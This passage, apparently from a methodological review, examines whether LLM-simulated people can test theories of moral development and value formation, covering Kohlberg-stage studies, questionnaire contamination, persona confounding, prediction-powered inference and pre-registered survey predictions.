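Kohlberg's stages offer another way to compare models with people at different points in life. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) describes two newer alternatives to his interviews. James Rest's Defining Issues Test is multiple-choice. Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test measures how consistently people apply moral principles when they rate arguments for and against a decision.

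The Defining Issues Test is the easiest to give to a model. In an example from *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), a man called Timmy has to choose between fixing a software bug and attending a friend's wedding. The respondent first decides what Timmy should do, then picks the four most important of twelve considerations and ranks them. Whether Timmy will be fired is a lower-stage consideration than what his conscience requires. The test gives separate scores for personal interest, maintaining social norms and post-conventional reasoning, as *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) explains.

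*Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reported that ChatGPT may have scored about as well as undergraduates on a short version of a moral reasoning test. But this version has only three dilemmas, including Kohlberg's famous story about stealing a drug. Choosing a principled argument from a list is also easier than producing one.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, had 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, write their own explanations for six dilemmas. They then used language models to assign each explanation to a stage. The human figures are approximate norms.

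| Stage | Models' explanations | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The models gave post-conventional reasons in 86 per cent of their answers, compared with about 20 per cent for people. Their reasoning also varied much less between dilemmas than people's. Their average stage of moral reasoning ranged from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Asking the models to think step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

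Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it. They attribute it to post-training, which rewards answers that mention rights and universal principles. That is plausible, but they didn't compare assistants with their base models. The scoring could also contribute, because a model acting as judge may rate an explanation at a high stage based on its vocabulary alone.

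They also found that some models combined high-stage reasons with choices more typical of lower stages, which they regard as incoherent. This criticism is less convincing, because in Kohlberg's theory people at any stage can reach either verdict.

The results describe default answers, as the prompts didn't specify an age or a country. They suggest that a simulated child would have to answer very differently from the model's default, but they don't show whether a persona prompt could achieve this. Researchers could test this by giving the same dilemmas to personas of different ages in several countries and checking whether the stages rise in Kohlberg's order and at the speeds observed in each country.

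### A simulated upbringing

*Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (Ming, 2025) simulated the lives of 2,500 American personas up to age 65, using four copies of each. Two copies received training in psychological resilience, one at age 6 and the other at 18, and the other two received a sham treatment at the same ages. In each simulated year, a copy experienced an event such as a job loss and described its response. Software then used the response to update the copy's wealth, health and other characteristics.

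Copying the personas makes it possible to train the same simulated person at age 6 in one copy and at 18 in another, which is impossible with real people. Training at 6 raised lifetime wealth more than twice as much as training at 18. Ming describes this as evidence of a developmental window, but there are simpler explanations. The training consisted of instructions that stayed in the prompt, so they applied for 59 years when given at 6 and 47 when given at 18, and early gains had longer to accumulate. At every step, the model also received findings from a collection of 3,917 research articles, which may already have described the benefits of early intervention.

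The study measured wealth, health and well-being, not values. A similar experiment on values could give the same persona a secure or an insecure childhood and then ask it survey questions at age 40. Tools for such simulations include *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which provides 50 scenarios that users can run without programming, including one on life course theory.

None of these studies tests a theory of how values form in different cultures. Daryani and colleagues and Saha and colleagues compare whole societies, and a model could reproduce a society's change perfectly without showing whether people had changed their minds or younger generations had replaced older ones. Pi and colleagues use fixed age brackets, and Atif and colleagues follow simulated adults through a few conversations. None of them follows a birth cohort, although the WVS records respondents' ages. Researchers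 could ask a model to answer as Germans born in the 1950s would have in 2006 and in 2018, then compare its answers with real ones.

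## Whether a simulation can test or formalise a theory of value formation

Researchers who study value formation could use simulated people in four ways. They could use them to suggest hypotheses, to stand in for real people in a pilot study, or to test a theory, treating changes in the simulated people's values as evidence about real people's values. They could also use the simulation as the theory's formal model, which specifies exactly how experience turns into values. Accuracy matters less for hypotheses and pilots, because researchers still base their conclusions on real people's answers.

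Inglehart's theory predicts that people who grew up in scarcity will still rank order and stable prices above free speech decades later. To try this on simulated respondents, a researcher could write pairs of personas that differ in one sentence, so that one "often went hungry as a child" and the other "never went without anything". She would then ask both the World Values Survey questions behind the post-materialist index. If the simulated answers fit the theory, the secure personas will choose free speech more often.

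### Hypotheses and pilot studies

A researcher who uses a simulation only to get ideas risks little. Suppose the simulated answers depend on whether a respondent went hungry, and also on whether the hunger ended before the age of ten. She can look for that pattern in data on real people and drop the idea if it isn't there.

A pilot study has to help a researcher choose between ideas. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a strategy called "simulate-then-validate", in which researchers try many designs on simulated people and run only the most promising ones with real people. This saves effort only if simulated results can distinguish real effects from false ones. In one replication of 156 experiments that the paper reviews, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83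 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Suppose one model had both rates, and 10 of the researcher's 100 hypotheses about childhood were true. The model would support about 8 of the true hypotheses and 75 of the false ones, so a hypothesis it supported would be no more likely to be true than one picked at random. The real situation is probably somewhat better, because some of the human studies will have missed real effects.

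Models are better at ranking effects by size. Across 70 American survey experiments, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were too large on average. Anthis and colleagues cite this study as some of the best evidence for simulation, because GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in effects after an adjustment for measurement error. They recommend exploratory work, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. Hullman and colleagues are more cautious, since many effects in social science are small and even a slight bias in the model could produce many false leads.

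Stanford University (2025) lists testing assumptions, running pilots and estimating sample sizes among the uses of simulated people. Estimating sample sizes is riskier than ranking. In the American data that Bisbee and colleagues studied, the simulation implied a far smaller sample than was needed.

### The argument for a test

No one can assign children to poverty at random, so an experiment on simulated childhoods is an attractive substitute. For its results to count as evidence about people, the following argument would have to work:

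1. Simulated answers vary with upbringing and circumstances as people's answers do.
2. The model learned this from how people live and write, not from the theory or the survey results.
3. Changing one detail of a persona changes only that detail.
4. All this holds for cultures with little text.
5. Therefore, the effect of upbringing on simulated people's values is evidence of its effect on real people's.

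### Whether simulated answers follow upbringing

The experiments that models predict well are mostly a poor guide to the first premise. Participants typically read a message or scenario and respond soon afterwards, whereas Inglehart's theory concerns childhood conditions that affect answers decades later. No human experiment of that kind exists to compare with the simulation. Researchers have only surveys, in which people who grew up poor also differ in other ways, including how long they stayed at school.

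A simulation could match the surveys perfectly without helping to decide between theories. It would reproduce an association between scarcity and materialist values, which fits both Inglehart's explanation and Duch and Taylor's view that schooling is what matters.

Accurate average answers aren't enough for this premise either. Suppose people who grew up in scarcity score 40 out of 100 on post-materialist values and those who grew up in security score 50. A model gives 35 and 55. If the groups are the same size, the model's overall average is exactly right, but it has doubled the effect of upbringing from 10 points to 20. Hullman and colleagues point out that this happens whenever a model's errors are related to the variable under study. In a demonstration they describe, a model labelled data with 90 per cent accuracy, but a regression on those labels had a bias of about 30 per cent, and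 its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

### What the model has already read

Social scientists have discussed Inglehart's theory since he set it out in 1971. A model could give the answers the theory predicts because its training text shows how hunger affects people, or because that text explains the theory. In the second case, the match would not be evidence for the theory, because the model would be repeating it.

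There is good evidence that models have learned the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four of them, including a 40-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. When the researchers hid the most informative word of an item, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. The models were nearly perfect at naming the trait or value an item measures. When GPT-5 was told to answer so as to reach a target score, it missed by only 0.1 points on average, while random answers would miss by about two.

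Not all of these results show memorisation. A model can infer that an item about obeying rules measures conformity without having seen the item before. When Han and colleagues asked models for an item by its number alone, the attempts were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait. But a model can spoil a test without having memorised the exact wording. If it can recognise that a question measures post-materialism and that the persona had a poor childhood, it can give the answer Inglehart's theory predicts.

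Instructing the model to ignore what it knows may not work. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) describes personas written to know nothing about the items they rated. Each real item had an invented twin that looked similar but none of the models claimed to recognise. Across 145,560 ratings, the personas still rated the real items differently from their twins. The direction of the difference varied with the type of question, so averaging over all the questions could hide the difference.

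Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that many claimed predictions are retrodictions, in which a model "predicts" events that its training text may already cover. They add that removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't reliably solve this, because a model may still infer which case the prompt describes.

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy despite leakage. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that defined a complete set of scenarios in advance, such as every combination of a game's rules, and compared the model with people on a random sample. This gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy over the whole set, even if the model has memorised some scenarios. But it doesn't show why the model was accurate, which matters when testing a theory.

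### Changing one detail

The third premise requires the two personas to be the same person apart from the hunger. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that models don't hold the rest of a situation constant. They had GPT-4o mini act as a shopper considering one of 40 supermarket products, varied the price from zero to twice the usual amount, and asked it to fill in details the prompt had left out. When the current price was higher, the simulated shopper reported having paid more last time and gave higher prices for competing products, whereas changing a price tag in an experiment with people can't change what they paid in the past.

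These hidden changes may have distorted the results. Among about 1,000 Americans, fewer were willing to buy a product as its price rose. The simulated shoppers became more willing at first and less willing only at higher prices, perhaps because a high price suggested that everything else in the shop cost more too.

Mentioning childhood hunger in a prompt implies even more than mentioning a price. If the prompt gives no other background, the model may also infer less schooling, an earlier birth year, a poorer region or a more religious family. Any of these could make the persona more materialist, and schooling is the main alternative to Inglehart's explanation.

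The researcher could state that both personas finished university. Gui and Toubia found that this kind of remedy helps only up to a point. Describing the shopper's demographics improved their simulation. But when they also fixed the price of a competing product, simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it otherwise. Real shoppers pay less attention to price comparisons. In another test, as they increased the number of facts about each person from 14 to 30, the predictions improved at first but then got worse. A persona whose prompt mentions both hunger and university may likewise answer as though these were the two most important facts about its life.

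Gui and Toubia argue that the underlying problem is ambiguity. The prompt about hunger could be asking either of two questions:

- What do adults who went hungry as children value?
- What would these adults value if they had gone hungry as children and nothing else about their early circumstances had been different?

A prompt describing a respondent who went hungry can stand for two questions: what people who went hungry value, and how going hungry affects what a person values. The answers differ if people who went hungry also differ in other ways. Since the prompt is the same for both questions, no model can answer both correctly, however advanced it is. Models learn mostly from descriptions of the world as it is, so they are likely to answer the first question, while the theory concerns the second.

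Their solution is to tell the model about the experiment. The revised prompt describes the model as an expert predicting what customers will do and explains that the price was drawn at random. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1 and more than 60 per cent.

But for upbringing, this solution makes leakage worse. The researcher would have to ask an expert to predict the results of an experiment that randomly assigned some children to go hungry. Nobody has run such an experiment, so the most relevant material in the model's training text is likely to be theories such as Inglehart's.

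### Cultures with little text

Hullman and colleagues note that models can be less accurate for groups poorly represented online, and the simulated answers for such groups may vary less. This is a particular problem for theories of value formation, because the best evidence for choosing between them may come from societies with little text. Inglehart, for example, argues against an effect of ageing on the grounds that young and old people have similar values in poor countries without growth. A model that has learned from Western text that the young are more liberal might simulate a generation gap that these countries don't have.

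Anthis and colleagues are optimistic that researchers can overcome such problems, and note that most studies have used only a few of the available methods for improving accuracy. They suggest richer descriptions of each person, training on social-science data, and repeated evaluation as models improve. These could strengthen the first and fourth premises. But a better model doesn't remove ambiguity from a prompt, and leakage may increase, since Han and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to have memorised the questionnaires better.

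### Combining simulated and human answers

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated answers. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then rely on it in another. They usually don't check for leakage. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, and only one compared a model with people on new scenarios. In statistical calibration, researchers collect some human answers to the question they are studying and use them to correct the simulated ones.

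The best-known method of calibration is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Suppose a researcher wants to know the average post-materialism score in a country. She surveys n people, and the model predicts each one's answer from that person's profile. It also predicts answers for N other profiles drawn from the same population. Her estimate is

θ = Ȳ − λ · (f̄ₙ − f̄_N)

Ȳ is the average human answer, f̄ₙ is the average prediction for the same people, and f̄_N is the average prediction for the other people. The weight λ determines how much the predictions count.

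For example, 100 people have an average score of 62, and the model predicts an average of 70 for them and 72 for 10,000 others. Its predictions for the sample are 8 points too high, but an error that raises both averages equally cancels out, whatever its size. The 2-point difference between the predicted averages suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many materialists. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 62 − 0.5 × (70 − 72), or 63.

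The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best choice of λ the variance of the estimate is

Var(θ) = (σ² / n) · [1 − ρ² · N / (n + N)]

where σ² is the variance of people's answers. With unlimited simulated answers, N / (n + N) approaches 1, so n human answers are worth n / (1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.2, 100 human answers are worth about 104, and at 0.5 they are worth about 133. If the model's predictions are useless, λ should be close to zero and the estimate is nearly the human average. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced this way of choosing λ, shows that in large samples the result is never less precise than human data alone.

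The gains so far have mostly been small. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose treating simulated answers as "potentially informative observations", with human answers as the gold standard. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. In the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) puts the largest gains in studies of human participants at about 15 per cent and attributes this partly to how unpredictable people are. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a larger gain in one setting, where predictions were worth adding nearly 50 per cent more participants.

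PPI can therefore slightly reduce the number of human answers needed to test Inglehart's theory, but the test still depends on those answers. When the test compares people who grew up in scarcity with people who grew up in security, the gain in precision depends on how well the model's answers correlate with human answers within each group. If a model gives the same answer for every persona who grew up in scarcity and another for every persona who grew up in security, it adds no precision to the comparison, even if both answers exactly match the group averages.

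The basic formula also assumes that respondents are independent, but people in the same country resemble one another. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that ignoring such grouping in data on television news produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value less than 60 per cent of the time. The guarantee for their corrected version requires a large number of groups, and a single wave of the WVS covers fewer than a hundred countries. If nobody in a country has answered the question, there are no responses from that country to calibrate against.

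### Simulated people as training data

Anthis and colleagues suggest that accurate simulations could also supply data for training AI systems. To learn what people value, a system needs many examples of their judgements, which are expensive to collect from humans. Simulated people could provide these examples in large numbers, including for situations that researchers have rarely asked anyone about.

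Without human answers to correct the data, however, the new system would also learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator had learned Inglehart's theory from its training text, its simulated people would behave as the theory predicts, and the new system would learn the theory as though it were an observation about people. Anthis and colleagues include text generated by language models among the training data that may not reflect how people behave.

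Gui and Toubia's results suggest that labelling the source of the data can reduce such problems. They trained GPT-4o mini on answers from their survey of shoppers, then repeated the training with irrelevant records of Amazon purchases mixed in. The extra records raised the average error from 0.134 to 0.233 when the prompts didn't explain where the data came from, but only from 0.113 to 0.120 when they did. But the Amazon records came from real people, so the experiment doesn't show that a label would protect a system from false assumptions in simulated data.

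### Writing the theory down as a model

To formalise a theory of value formation, researchers have to specify what state a person is in, how experience changes that state, and which numbers they will estimate from human data. A simple version for the scarcity case could be

v(t + 1) = v(t) + k(age) · [s(t) − v(t)]

Here v is a person's post-materialism score from 0 to 100, s is how secure life is in a given year on the same scale, and k is the share of the gap between v and s that closes each year. Under Inglehart's theory, k is large in childhood and close to zero in adulthood. If adults keep learning new values, k stays well above zero. A researcher would represent the rival explanation by replacing s with a measure of schooling.

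The equation makes the disagreement measurable. Suppose someone reaches age 18 with a score of 30, then lives in secure conditions, rated 80, for twenty years. At age 38, their score is 39 if k is 0.01 and 74 if k is 0.1. Researchers could estimate k from the average scores of birth cohorts in earlier surveys and check the estimate against later surveys.

A language model isn't a formal model in this sense. A persona's state is the text in the prompt. The rule that turns this text into answers is spread over billions of parameters, which developers set by training the model to predict text and please users, so the researcher can't read k from them. She could estimate k by giving personas different life histories, but this would be the language model's k, and she would still have to compare it with people's.

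Wu and colleagues think that social simulations should explain patterns rather than copy a society in detail. Their example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people follow simple rules for moving based on who their neighbours are. The model shows how segregation can arise without reproducing any particular city, and anyone can check each step. Adding detail to make a simulation more realistic also adds assumptions, which makes it harder to tell why it produces a given result.

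Wu and colleagues also argue that language models tend to act like an "average persona" and show too little variation to simulate many social processes. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, most compared their results with human data, but fewer than half checked whether the simulated people varied as much as real ones. Where the variation is too small, they recommend claiming only general patterns. In the scarcity case, the researcher could report that simulated people with secure childhoods supported free speech more, but not how much more.

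Language models can still help to build a formal model. Hullman and colleagues suggest using them to propose possible causal structures and to generate artificial data for testing an analysis before the real data are available. They also describe a study that turned a language model's explanation of behaviour into a new cognitive model and measured how well it predicted people's choices. For example, a language model might suggest that hunger matters only if a child's neighbours are better off. The researcher could add that condition to the equation and check whether the equation then fits the survey data better. The suggestion would be useful even if the language model's explanation of its own answers were false, because the researcher would use human data to decide whether to keep the condition.

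### Predictions made before the survey

A researcher can rule out leakage of survey results by making the model's predictions before anyone has answered the questions. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, did this with a survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, using that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, then answered 22 questions new to the 2026 survey. Bafna and colleagues registered its predictions and their analysis method before interviewing began, and later compared the predictions with the answers of 1,161 residents.

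They measured how well the simulation ranked the questions, for example from the largest to the smallest difference between two groups. To estimate the best possible result, they split the human respondents into random halves and compared the rankings from each half.

| What the researchers ranked | Correlation between simulation and people | Correlation between two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
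| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Two statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers predicted average answers much less well, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.19. The simulation therefore provided useful information about questions nobody in the survey had answered before. It did worst on political ideology, the comparison closest to values, but conservatives and liberals differed little on these everyday questions, so there was not much to predict. It also made some large mistakes. For example, it predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for less time than White residents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

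This is strong evidence for using simulations to choose survey questions, at least in one American city and county. The study didn't examine upbringing or changes in values, so it doesn't test a theory of value formation. A decisive test would apply the same method to a new wave of a cross-national survey. Data collection for the eighth wave of the World Values Survey has been under way since 2024, so a full test would probably need a later wave or another survey.

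The researchers would first choose a model whose training ended before the interviews and keep it unchanged. They would also have to register the exact prompts and settings, because someone who chose these after seeing the results could make almost any model look good. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of building a simulated sample and found that a few choices could greatly change how well it matched human data.

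The predictions should concern cases where the theories disagree. Suppose living standards in a country fell while people now in their twenties were children, but they spent longer at school than people now in their forties. Inglehart's theory predicts that the younger group will be less post-materialist than the older one, once researchers allow for any effect of current conditions. The schooling explanation predicts the opposite, as does the general assumption that every society modernises. The test should include several such countries, some with little text online. Researchers would need survey questions about childhood conditions or economic records from those years.

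Researchers would register predictions from the language model, from a formal version of each theory, and from simple rules, such as assuming no change since the last survey. The simple rules matter because Daryani and colleagues found that models often got the direction of change right when nearly every country had moved the same way. The language model would have to predict more accurately than these rules in the countries where the theories' predictions differ.

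People's answers would then test the theories directly, whether or not the language model did well. If the model predicted better than every formal theory, it would probably have picked up something about value formation that the theories leave out, and researchers could vary its prompts to look for it. If it did no better than the best theory, it might only be applying that theory, because its training data could include Inglehart's work even if the predictions were registered before the results were known.
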